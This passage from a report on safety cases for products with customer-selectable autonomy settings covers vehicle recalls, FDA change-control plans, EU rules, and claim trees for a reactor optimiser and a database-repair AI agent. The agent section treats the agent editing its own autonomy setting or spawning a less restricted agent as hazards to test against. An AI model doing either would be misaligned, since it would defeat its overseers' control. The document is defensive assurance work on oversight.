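The United States has no comparable approval before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the road safety regulator, NHTSA, can require a recall if it finds a defect. In early 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars that had a test version of its Full Self-Driving software, which drives while a person supervises. Drivers could choose among driving profiles, some of which let the car roll at up to 5.6 miles an hour through a junction where every road had a stop sign.

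According to Tesla's recall report, the car rolled through a stop sign only if every road at the intersection had a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less, visibility was sufficient, and the car detected no relevant moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries related to the function. After two meetings with NHTSA, the company agreed to disable rolling stops through a software update.

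Tesla had to treat the setting that let its cars roll through stop signs as a defect, even though the driver had chosen it, was supervising the car and was legally responsible for stopping. A manufacturer therefore cannot rely on the customer's choice or supervision to excuse what a setting was designed to do. This does not make every risky setting a defect, because turning approval off is usually legal, whereas rolling through a stop sign is illegal whoever does it.

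The recall also shows how quickly a manufacturer can withdraw a setting from all its customers. That is useful after an accident, but if a vendor withdrew the unsupervised setting from a chemical plant overnight, the plant would need people qualified to approve the system's actions by the next shift.

### Change-control plans for medical devices

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer can get later changes approved in advance. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority to approve "predetermined change control plans" in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI software in December 2024. A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If a change passes the agreed tests, the manufacturer can release it without a new application.

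Suppose a program marks possible tumours for a radiologist to check. A plan might let the manufacturer retrain it for a new model of scanner if it still finds at least 90 per cent of the tumours in a specified test set. The manufacturer could not normally use the plan to remove the radiologist. In its guidance, the FDA advises keeping planned changes within a device's intended use, and advising a doctor is a different use from making the diagnosis. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA gave a move from "aid in diagnosis" to "definitive diagnosis" as an example of a change in intended use.

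A program that acts alone also requires different evidence. The manufacturer can test an aid by checking whether doctors do better with it than without it, but has to test the results of a program that acts alone on the kind of patients it will be used for. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist interpreting the images. In the company's test on 900 patients at ten primary care sites, it detected about 87 per cent of those with more than mild disease. At that rate, it would miss about 130 of every 1,000 such patients, and no specialist would have reviewed their images.

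A manufacturer could apply for both roles at the start, and a hospital that switched between them would then be using the device as intended. A plan could also cover improvements to a device that already acts alone. A plant and its assessor could similarly agree in advance on how to widen the optimiser's clamps in stages.

Change-control plans cover what the manufacturer changes, not what the hospital does. US law generally lets doctors use an authorised device for purposes outside its labelling. If busy radiologists stopped checking scans the program hadn't marked, the program would in effect be making the diagnosis, although the manufacturer had tested it only as an aid.

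### Evidence that neither party holds

These regimes require a great deal of evidence from the manufacturer about the product, but much less from anyone about how people use the setting.

| Regime | What the manufacturer supplies | What it leaves to the customer | Evidence that may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Risk assessment, instructions and means of testing the safety functions | Following the instructions, and certifying the machine again after a substantial modification | How the machine performs in an undocumented setting |
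| AI Act, for high-risk systems | Conformity assessment, instructions and oversight measures | Assigning overseers, monitoring and keeping logs | How many errors the overseers catch |
| British and UN vehicle rules | Evidence for each function and its operating limits | Taking over when asked, and keeping the vehicle insured | How people respond to requests after months of inattention |
| US change-control plans | Planned changes, test methods and pass marks | Keeping the device in its authorised role | How accurate the device is when staff treat its advice as final |

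The gap between duties and evidence is widest when a customer becomes the manufacturer or provider by accident. The customer has to show that a system it didn't develop is safe, and may lack the source code, training data and original test results. The AI Act requires the initial provider to hand over technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one. The water company that connected an advice-only system to its dosing pump could therefore have to meet all the provider's duties without any of the provider's evidence. The Machinery Regulation's article on substantial modification does not require the original manufacturer to help at all.

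The original provider may be just as poorly informed. Schnurr finds no direct duty on customers to tell the provider that they have modified a system. If the provider collects failure reports without knowing which autonomy setting each customer used, it cannot calculate a separate failure rate for the unsupervised setting.

Logs could fill part of the gap, but deployers of high-risk systems only have to keep automatically generated logs for six months. A company that then deleted them would need 12 identical units to have the six unit-years that the reactor's claim requires on record at any one time. The year of safety-decision data from self-evolving machines is only for demonstrating conformity to the authorities, and the Machinery Regulation does not give the factory a right to use that data in its own safety case.

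Evidence can also be lacking when products from different suppliers are used together. Schnurr describes a hospital where one company's program estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another company's program uses that estimate to set alarm thresholds on the ward. Low-risk patients get looser thresholds, to reduce false alarms. The first company releases an update, covered by its change-control plan, that makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The ward program then receives risk scores unlike those in its validation tests, and may miss patients who are getting worse. The first company has evidence that its update is an improvement, and the second that its alarms worked with the old scores, but nobody has evidence about how the updated combination performs unless the hospital tests the two programs together.

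## What should the safety case claim for each setting?

An assessor can certify a product with an autonomy setting in three ways: for the highest setting only, for each setting separately, or for a fixed operating envelope within which the customer may choose any setting. The best choice depends on who supplies the protection and whether engineers can specify the conditions that must never occur.

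### Three ways to certify

Certifying only the highest autonomy setting takes the least work because the assessor has just one to examine. If a robot arm that lifts castings is safe when nobody checks its paths, a customer seems to lose no safety by turning confirmation back on. A faulty selector also can't leave people with too little protection.

A lower autonomy setting is not always safer. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) warn in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* that an operator may misunderstand what a system is doing, take over, and make a safe situation dangerous. Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025) report in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* that participants at a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies expected a safety case to cover every mode of operation,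 including fallback modes. The assessor therefore has to compare the settings hazard by hazard.

This strategy suits products that have all their protection built in and are safe while they wait for approval. The robot arm qualifies if it stands still until someone confirms the path. Microsoft's Azure agent does not, because the fault continues while the agent waits for approval to repair it.

If each setting is certified separately, a customer who will always keep the approver can buy a cheaper trip. This approach suits products with a few fixed settings that require different things of people, such as a milling machine, a car with Level 2 and Level 3 features, or a medical program that either advises a doctor or makes the diagnosis. It does not suit a product that lets customers choose a setting for each of many types of action.

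The best objection to certifying each setting separately is that an accident can happen during a change from one to another. Three settings allow six such changes, and none of the three certificates covers them. Hawkins and colleagues mention a finding that drivers need around 35 seconds to stabilise an automated car's steering after taking over. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car travels almost a kilometre in that time, so the handover might not be acceptably safe even if automated and manual driving both are.

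With a fixed envelope, the safety case depends on the protective layer that enforces it. The customer can change the setting and the maker can retrain the model without a new safety argument, as long as the layer can handle the worst behavior either change could produce. This strategy suits processes with measurable hazards, such as distillation, and software agents whose worst actions a permission system can block. It is the strongest of the three strategies when engineers can specify the envelope, because it needs the least evidence about the learned component.

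However, an envelope protects people only from the hazards written into it, and a certificate may encourage them to forget the others. The maker also can't certify the envelope without the customer if the customer owns the trip that enforces it.

### A claim tree for the reactor

The safety case for the imaginary reactor needs a mixture of claims. The reactor's trip and relief valve can enforce limits that guard against a runaway, but the case also needs separate arguments about what people do in each setting and about the changes between settings.

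According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), the claim at the top of a safety case should identify the model version, the operating domain, who has authority over what, and how much risk is acceptable. For the reactor, it could read:

*With version 3.2 of the optimiser, feed concentrations of 10 to 20 per cent and catalyst up to 60 days old, the vessel bursts no more than once in 10,000 years, whichever setting the shift supervisor selects and while the setting is changing.*

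Four groups of claims support it, covering the hazards of each setting, the protection against those hazards, changes between settings, and the selector.

The main hazards differ between the settings:

- **Approval:** an operator accepts a bad setpoint, or a necessary reduction in temperature waits too long for someone to accept it.
- **Supervised:** the watcher notices a bad setpoint too late, or takes over from a good one and makes things worse.
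- **Unsupervised:** a frozen data link leaves an old setpoint in force for hours, or the temperature creeps up because nobody resets it.

Each claim about hazards and protection needs evidence, and the plant should write down in advance what would defeat it.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The plant knows the hazards of each setting | A hazard review for each setting, with operators present | An incident of a kind that the review missed |
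| The optimiser makes at most 0.5 hazardous choices a year | Six clean unit-years with this version in the same setting | Retraining, a new feedstock, or three hazardous choices in a year |
| In the approval setting, operators reject nine in ten hazardous proposals | 29 planted errors caught in a row | A new screen layout, a heavier workload, or several missed errors in later tests |
| The trip fails at most twice in 1,000 demands | 1,500 successful tests of identical trips | A bypass, a sensor shared with the optimiser, or a temperature rise faster than the tests covered |
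| With approval off, the relief valve fails at most once in ten demands, independently of the trip | 30 successful tests and a check for shared causes of failure | A closed isolation valve, or residue that blocks both the valve and the trip's sensor |

There is no claim about the watcher in the supervised setting, because the reactor meets its target without one.

The limit is three hazardous choices in a year because, if the true average were 0.5 a year, the optimiser would make three or more in only 1.4 per cent of years. It would make two or more in about 9 per cent. One hazardous choice is a reason to investigate, and three are a strong reason to stop believing the claim.

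A plant could remove the claim about the optimiser's error rate by buying a better trip. If the relief valve is in service and staff stop the reactor whenever the valve opens, the new trip must break no more than 0.001 times a year. That is about a quarter as often as the trip in the table breaks if the plant tests it once a year. With the better trip, the plant would no longer need six unit-years of observation after every retraining.

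This tree covers only a burst vessel. Toxic by-products would need their own tree, which would probably rely on laboratory tests of each batch before it leaves the site.

### Claims about changing the setting

The remaining claims cover the moment when somebody changes the setting, and the selector that puts the change into effect.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Only a shift supervisor can choose a more autonomous setting | Access tests, and a log of every change | A shared password, or a vendor's update that changes the setting |
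| The system enters a more autonomous setting only if the extra protection is working, and stays there only while it works | Tests that disable each protection in turn, both before and after the change | A check that runs only at the moment of entry |
| After a restart, an update or a lost signal, the system starts in the approval setting | Restart tests on every software release | A release with a different default |
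| People who rely on the old setting learn of the change before it happens | Acknowledgements from operators and work crews | A contractor who arrives after the notice went out |
| The system can return to approval at any time without creating a new danger | Timed drills, including night shifts | No qualified approver on site, or a last setpoint that becomes unsafe as the catalyst ages |
| The setting on the screen is the one in force | A harmless test proposal, left unapproved, that has no effect | A second route to the same result, such as the coolant flow |

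Hawkins and colleagues offer a systematic way to check changes. Their generic model has four states, because a system can be operating autonomously or not, and can be inside or outside its intended domain. They list all 12 possible transitions and comment on the safety of each. If the reactor's three settings replace the choice between autonomous and non-autonomous, there are six states and 30 transitions. Someone has to check all 30, although most will turn out to be harmless or impossible.

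Their example table describes resuming autonomous operation inside the domain as a normal transition that should be safe. That may be right for a ship returning to a wide channel, but on the reactor this transition removes the approver, so it needs more evidence than any other transition.

Returning to a lower setting can also go wrong. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal for governing robots after certification, distinguishes between withdrawing a robot's authority and stopping it. A robot moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair should bring the patient to a supported position before it stops. Similarly, suppose the optimiser has raised the feed rate but has not yet raised the cooling to match. Freezing its outputs at that point would heat the reactor, so the control system should either raise the cooling or return the feed rate to its previous level.

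Eide and Holt would also specify in advance who is qualified to take over, how quickly that person must respond, and what happens if nobody does. The last point matters at night, because if the system goes back to requiring approval while the only operator is at the other end of the site, nobody is available to give it.

Narrowing the system's domain may be a better option for the plant than requiring approval. When conditions get worse, Hawkins and colleagues would allow a system to keep its autonomy within a narrower domain, keep its domain with less autonomy, or reduce both. A car entering roadworks could drive itself more slowly, or keep its speed and hand everything except lane keeping to the driver. If one of the reactor's sensors fails at night, narrowing the clamps may be safer than suddenly asking a tired operator to judge setpoints.

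The claim about notice matters most to people who don't use the optimiser. A maintenance crew may have agreed to work beside the reactor because an operator was checking every setpoint. Habli and colleagues argue that a safety case should address who benefits and who bears the risk, and should rule out arrangements in which some groups bear risk without benefiting. If the plant turns approval off to increase production, the crew bears the risk without sharing the profit. Notice at least lets the crew postpone the work. People who live nearby can't avoid the risk that way, so they depend on the plant meeting its numerical target.

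### Conditions that unlock a higher setting

The vendor can't install the customer's trip or train the customer's staff, but it can require both for use of the unsupervised setting, either by listing them in the manual or by keeping the setting locked until the system detects that they are in place.

| Condition | What the control system can check | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The trip and relief valve are in service | Their status and the dates of their latest tests | Whether the tests resembled a real runaway |
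| A trained operator is on shift | A personal login linked to a training record | Whether the operator is alert and free to respond |
| The site has reviewed the hazards | A signed approval for this reactor and this software version | Whether the review was thorough |
| The optimiser has a good enough record | The number of decisions and of demands on the trip | Which rejected proposals were hazardous |

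There is a reasonable case for the manual. It costs little, it can include conditions that no sensor can detect, and, unlike a lock, it doesn't halt production when a training database is offline. A lock can also give false assurance, since a signature proves only that somebody signed. At Bayer CropScience, a password protected the safety interlocks, but supervisors stayed logged in so that operators could bypass the interlocks.

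The case for a lock is stronger for a condition that can change during a shift. An operator who turns approval off at 3 a.m. is unlikely to read the manual first, and may not know that a technician has just isolated the relief valve. While the valve is out of service, the unsupervised reactor is ten times more likely to burst. The system should check the valve continuously. For a condition that changes slowly, such as the hazard review, a signature with an expiry date is probably enough. The lock should apply only to changes towards more autonomy, so that a missing signature never stops anyone from turning approval back on.

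*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* describes how software could enforce such conditions. It distinguishes evidence that is valid from evidence that applies to the current situation. A trip test from last month may still be valid, but it no longer applies if the plant has since changed to a catalyst that needs a lower trip point. When the evidence for an agent's authority stops applying, that authority shrinks, for example from acting alone to acting only with approval. It can grow again when new evidence arrives, but never beyond a ceiling the agent's owner has set.

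Each change in authority gets a new number, and a gate checks the number just before an action takes effect. Suppose the optimiser schedules a setpoint for 2:10 a.m., and a technician isolates the relief valve at 2:05. Isolating the valve changes the optimiser's authority, so the setpoint has an old number and the gate rejects it. Without this check, a system returned to the approval setting could still carry out actions it had queued earlier. So far the evidence comes only from scripted scenarios with a simulated stockbroker, so a plant would have to test the idea on its own equipment.

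A good record is the hardest condition to specify. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for laboratories that run their own experiments, would let a system move up a level only after enough operations without an incident, typically hundreds. After an incident, the system would drop back automatically and stay there until people had found the cause and verified the correction. But 300 successes in a row show only that the failure rate is probably below 1 per cent. That may be enough for routine pipetting. On the reactor, 300 decisions would take six years and would support only the limit of 0.5 hazardous choices a year.

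### What existing frameworks add and leave out

Several frameworks for AI safety cases supply parts of the tree, so engineers don't have to invent all of it. The main gap in these frameworks is that they include little about customers changing the level of autonomy after the sale.

SACE is useful for writing requirements that apply only in one setting. It recommends a standard form for requirements that hold while a system is in a particular state, such as "While the optimiser is in the unsupervised setting, the control system shall reject setpoints above 155°C." However, SACE covers only the work that engineers do before deployment, and it deals with transitions mainly when a system crosses the boundary of its operating domain. When a supervisor turns approval off because two operators are ill, the system crosses no such boundary, since the feed, catalyst and equipment have not changed.

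Habli and colleagues' BIG argument also covers the organisation around the machine. Human oversight is one of its safeguards, and an employer can weaken it without changing the product. Staff who don't feel safe disagreeing with an AI system will reject fewer of its proposals. The evidence for the approver should therefore include how managers treat an operator who rejects a profitable setpoint that turns out to have been safe. The BIG argument can include such evidence, but it has no separate claims for a product whose oversight varies from one shift to the next.

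*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing how a change of setting affects a safety argument. The paper, mostly by researchers at the Australian science agency CSIRO, classifies the claims that a safety case can make. One type of claim depends on controls that limit what the system can do. The paper's example is "System X cannot issue direct actuation commands to industrial equipment." This is true of an optimiser in the approval setting but becomes false once the optimiser can write setpoints itself. Any claim of this type should state the settings in which it holds.

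Removing a person can also remove the evidence for a claim, as a worked example from Lee and colleagues shows. A government used an AI system to replace one of the two people who scored each bid for a contract. On 200 synthetic bids, the inconsistency between the AI system and a person was 2.8 per cent, compared with 3.0 per cent between two people. Lee and colleagues conclude that the new arrangement is at least as consistent as the old one. If the government later let the AI system score bids alone, there would be no second score to compare, so the inconsistency could no longer be measured.

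Lee and colleagues also reviewed 112 studies and found that at most a tenth linked safety claims to monitoring during operation. This omission is serious for an autonomy setting because several claims in the reactor's safety case can become false on an ordinary working day.

The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose for AI agents could help with enforcement. A developer would store the certificate with the agent's other data, where a customer's system could read it and block any setting above the certified maximum. Feng and colleagues also suggest testing different abilities at different levels. For an agent that acts mostly alone, assessors would concentrate on long-term planning. For one that works with people, they would concentrate on how well it judges when to ask for help.

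One suggestion is that evidence about an agent's autonomy level could support a safety case, for example by showing that the agent consults its user before acting. That support is weak unless a gate outside the model makes the agent wait for the user. A plant could also be certified for the unsupervised setting and still have no protection against a runaway.

### Re-examining the case after a change

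The tree lists what would defeat each claim, but somebody has to notice when that happens. Eide and Holt propose continuously comparing a system with its state at certification. They define that state as a region, because a healthy system varies a little from day to day. They measure how far the system has moved outside the region in four respects: the model's behaviour, its tested abilities, its performance at work, and its environment.

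If one of the first three moves too far, the system automatically loses some of its authority. It can gain more only after people have reviewed the evidence. Eide and Holt defend this asymmetry by arguing that a mistaken restriction reduces production somewhat, whereas a mistaken extension can cause irreversible harm. Better results don't automatically justify more autonomy, since a system may score higher because its tasks have become easier.

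If the environment gradually drifts away from the conditions in the certification tests, they call for a new certificate or a revised operating domain, not a reduction in authority. They are right that the system itself may not have deteriorated, but their response seems too lenient for the reactor. Once the feedstock has changed so much that the old tests don't cover it, those tests no longer support the claim about the optimiser's error rate. The plant should return to the approval setting during the review and check that its operators can still recognise a bad setpoint for the new feedstock.

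Eide and Holt leave open whether the mechanism that withdraws authority needs a SIL. For this reactor, the numbers in the tree imply that a mechanism that only just meets SIL 1 is good enough. Suppose maintenance takes the relief valve out of service for 1 per cent of the year, or about 88 hours. If the reactor stays unsupervised during those hours, its average burst rate rises by 9 per cent. If the control system returns it to approval nine times in ten, and the approver catches nine in ten errors, the rise is about 1 per cent. A plant with no margin in its target would have to offset that 1 per cent by reducing risk elsewhere.

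A system that has lost its authority also needs a way to regain it. Eide and Holt suggest a period in which people confirm every consequential action, then a supervised trial, and then an audit of what went wrong. Any confirmed failure would become a required test in the next certification. They argue that operators would have a reason to hide problems without a clear way to regain authority. The proposal is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it on real or simulated operating data. Eide and Holt also work for a company that develops tools of this kind.

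Software can help keep the written argument up to date. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a program that regenerates parts of a safety case whenever a specification or verification result changes. On the reactor, this could prevent engineers from relying on a calculation for last year's clamps, but it would not detect that residue had blocked the relief valve.

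### The same tree for a software agent

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to repair faults in its customer database and wants to turn approval off. According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), traditional assurance cases assume that the product and the body of evidence are fairly stable, and that people manage the changes. All three assumptions are less reliable for AI agents, because their models, instructions and tools may change every few weeks, and other AI tools may select or summarise the evidence about them.

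The claim that the company knows the hazards becomes much weaker, because nobody can list every command that might delete a record. The company can instead list the results it wants to prevent, such as losing customer records or sending them to outsiders, and look for a barrier against each.

The claim about the error rate loses its support too. If the agent runs 1,000 commands a day and one in 100,000 destroys data, the agent will destroy data three or four times a year. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher would take 300,000 commands without such an error, or 300 days on one version. The vendor will probably have replaced that version long before then.

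Keeping the approver restores the missing support only if the company measures what share of errors its own staff catch. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers refused 13.6 per cent of clearly dangerous commands, far below the 90 per cent required for the reactor's approval setting.

The company can still make claims about protection where it can use a conventional barrier. If the database makes a copy every hour and the agent's account can't reach the copies, the company can claim that no command from the agent will destroy more than an hour's work. To support the claim, the company would use the agent's account to try to delete the copies, and would regularly test restoring the database from them. The claim would be false if a fault corrupted records slowly and the company deleted the last good copy before anyone noticed.

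The claims about the selector and about who may change it also carry over, but they need different tests. The company has to show that the agent can't edit the file that stores its setting or start a second agent with fewer restrictions. Rules that let certain commands run without approval count as changes of setting, so the same people should authorise them and the same log should record them.

Returning to approval is easy for a single command but harder in the middle of a long task. If the agent has moved half of the customer records to a new format, stopping it may leave a database that neither the old software nor the new can read. The company could require that such changes either finish completely or leave the original untouched, and could test this by interrupting the agent at random moments.

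No barrier in the tree can recall a customer's data once it has left the company. The company could block all outside connections, but some repairs may need one. In that case, it could turn approval off for work inside the database and keep it for anything that goes outside, which would leave the approvers with far fewer requests to read. It should still plant errors among those requests, because the safety case would depend on how many errors the approvers catch.
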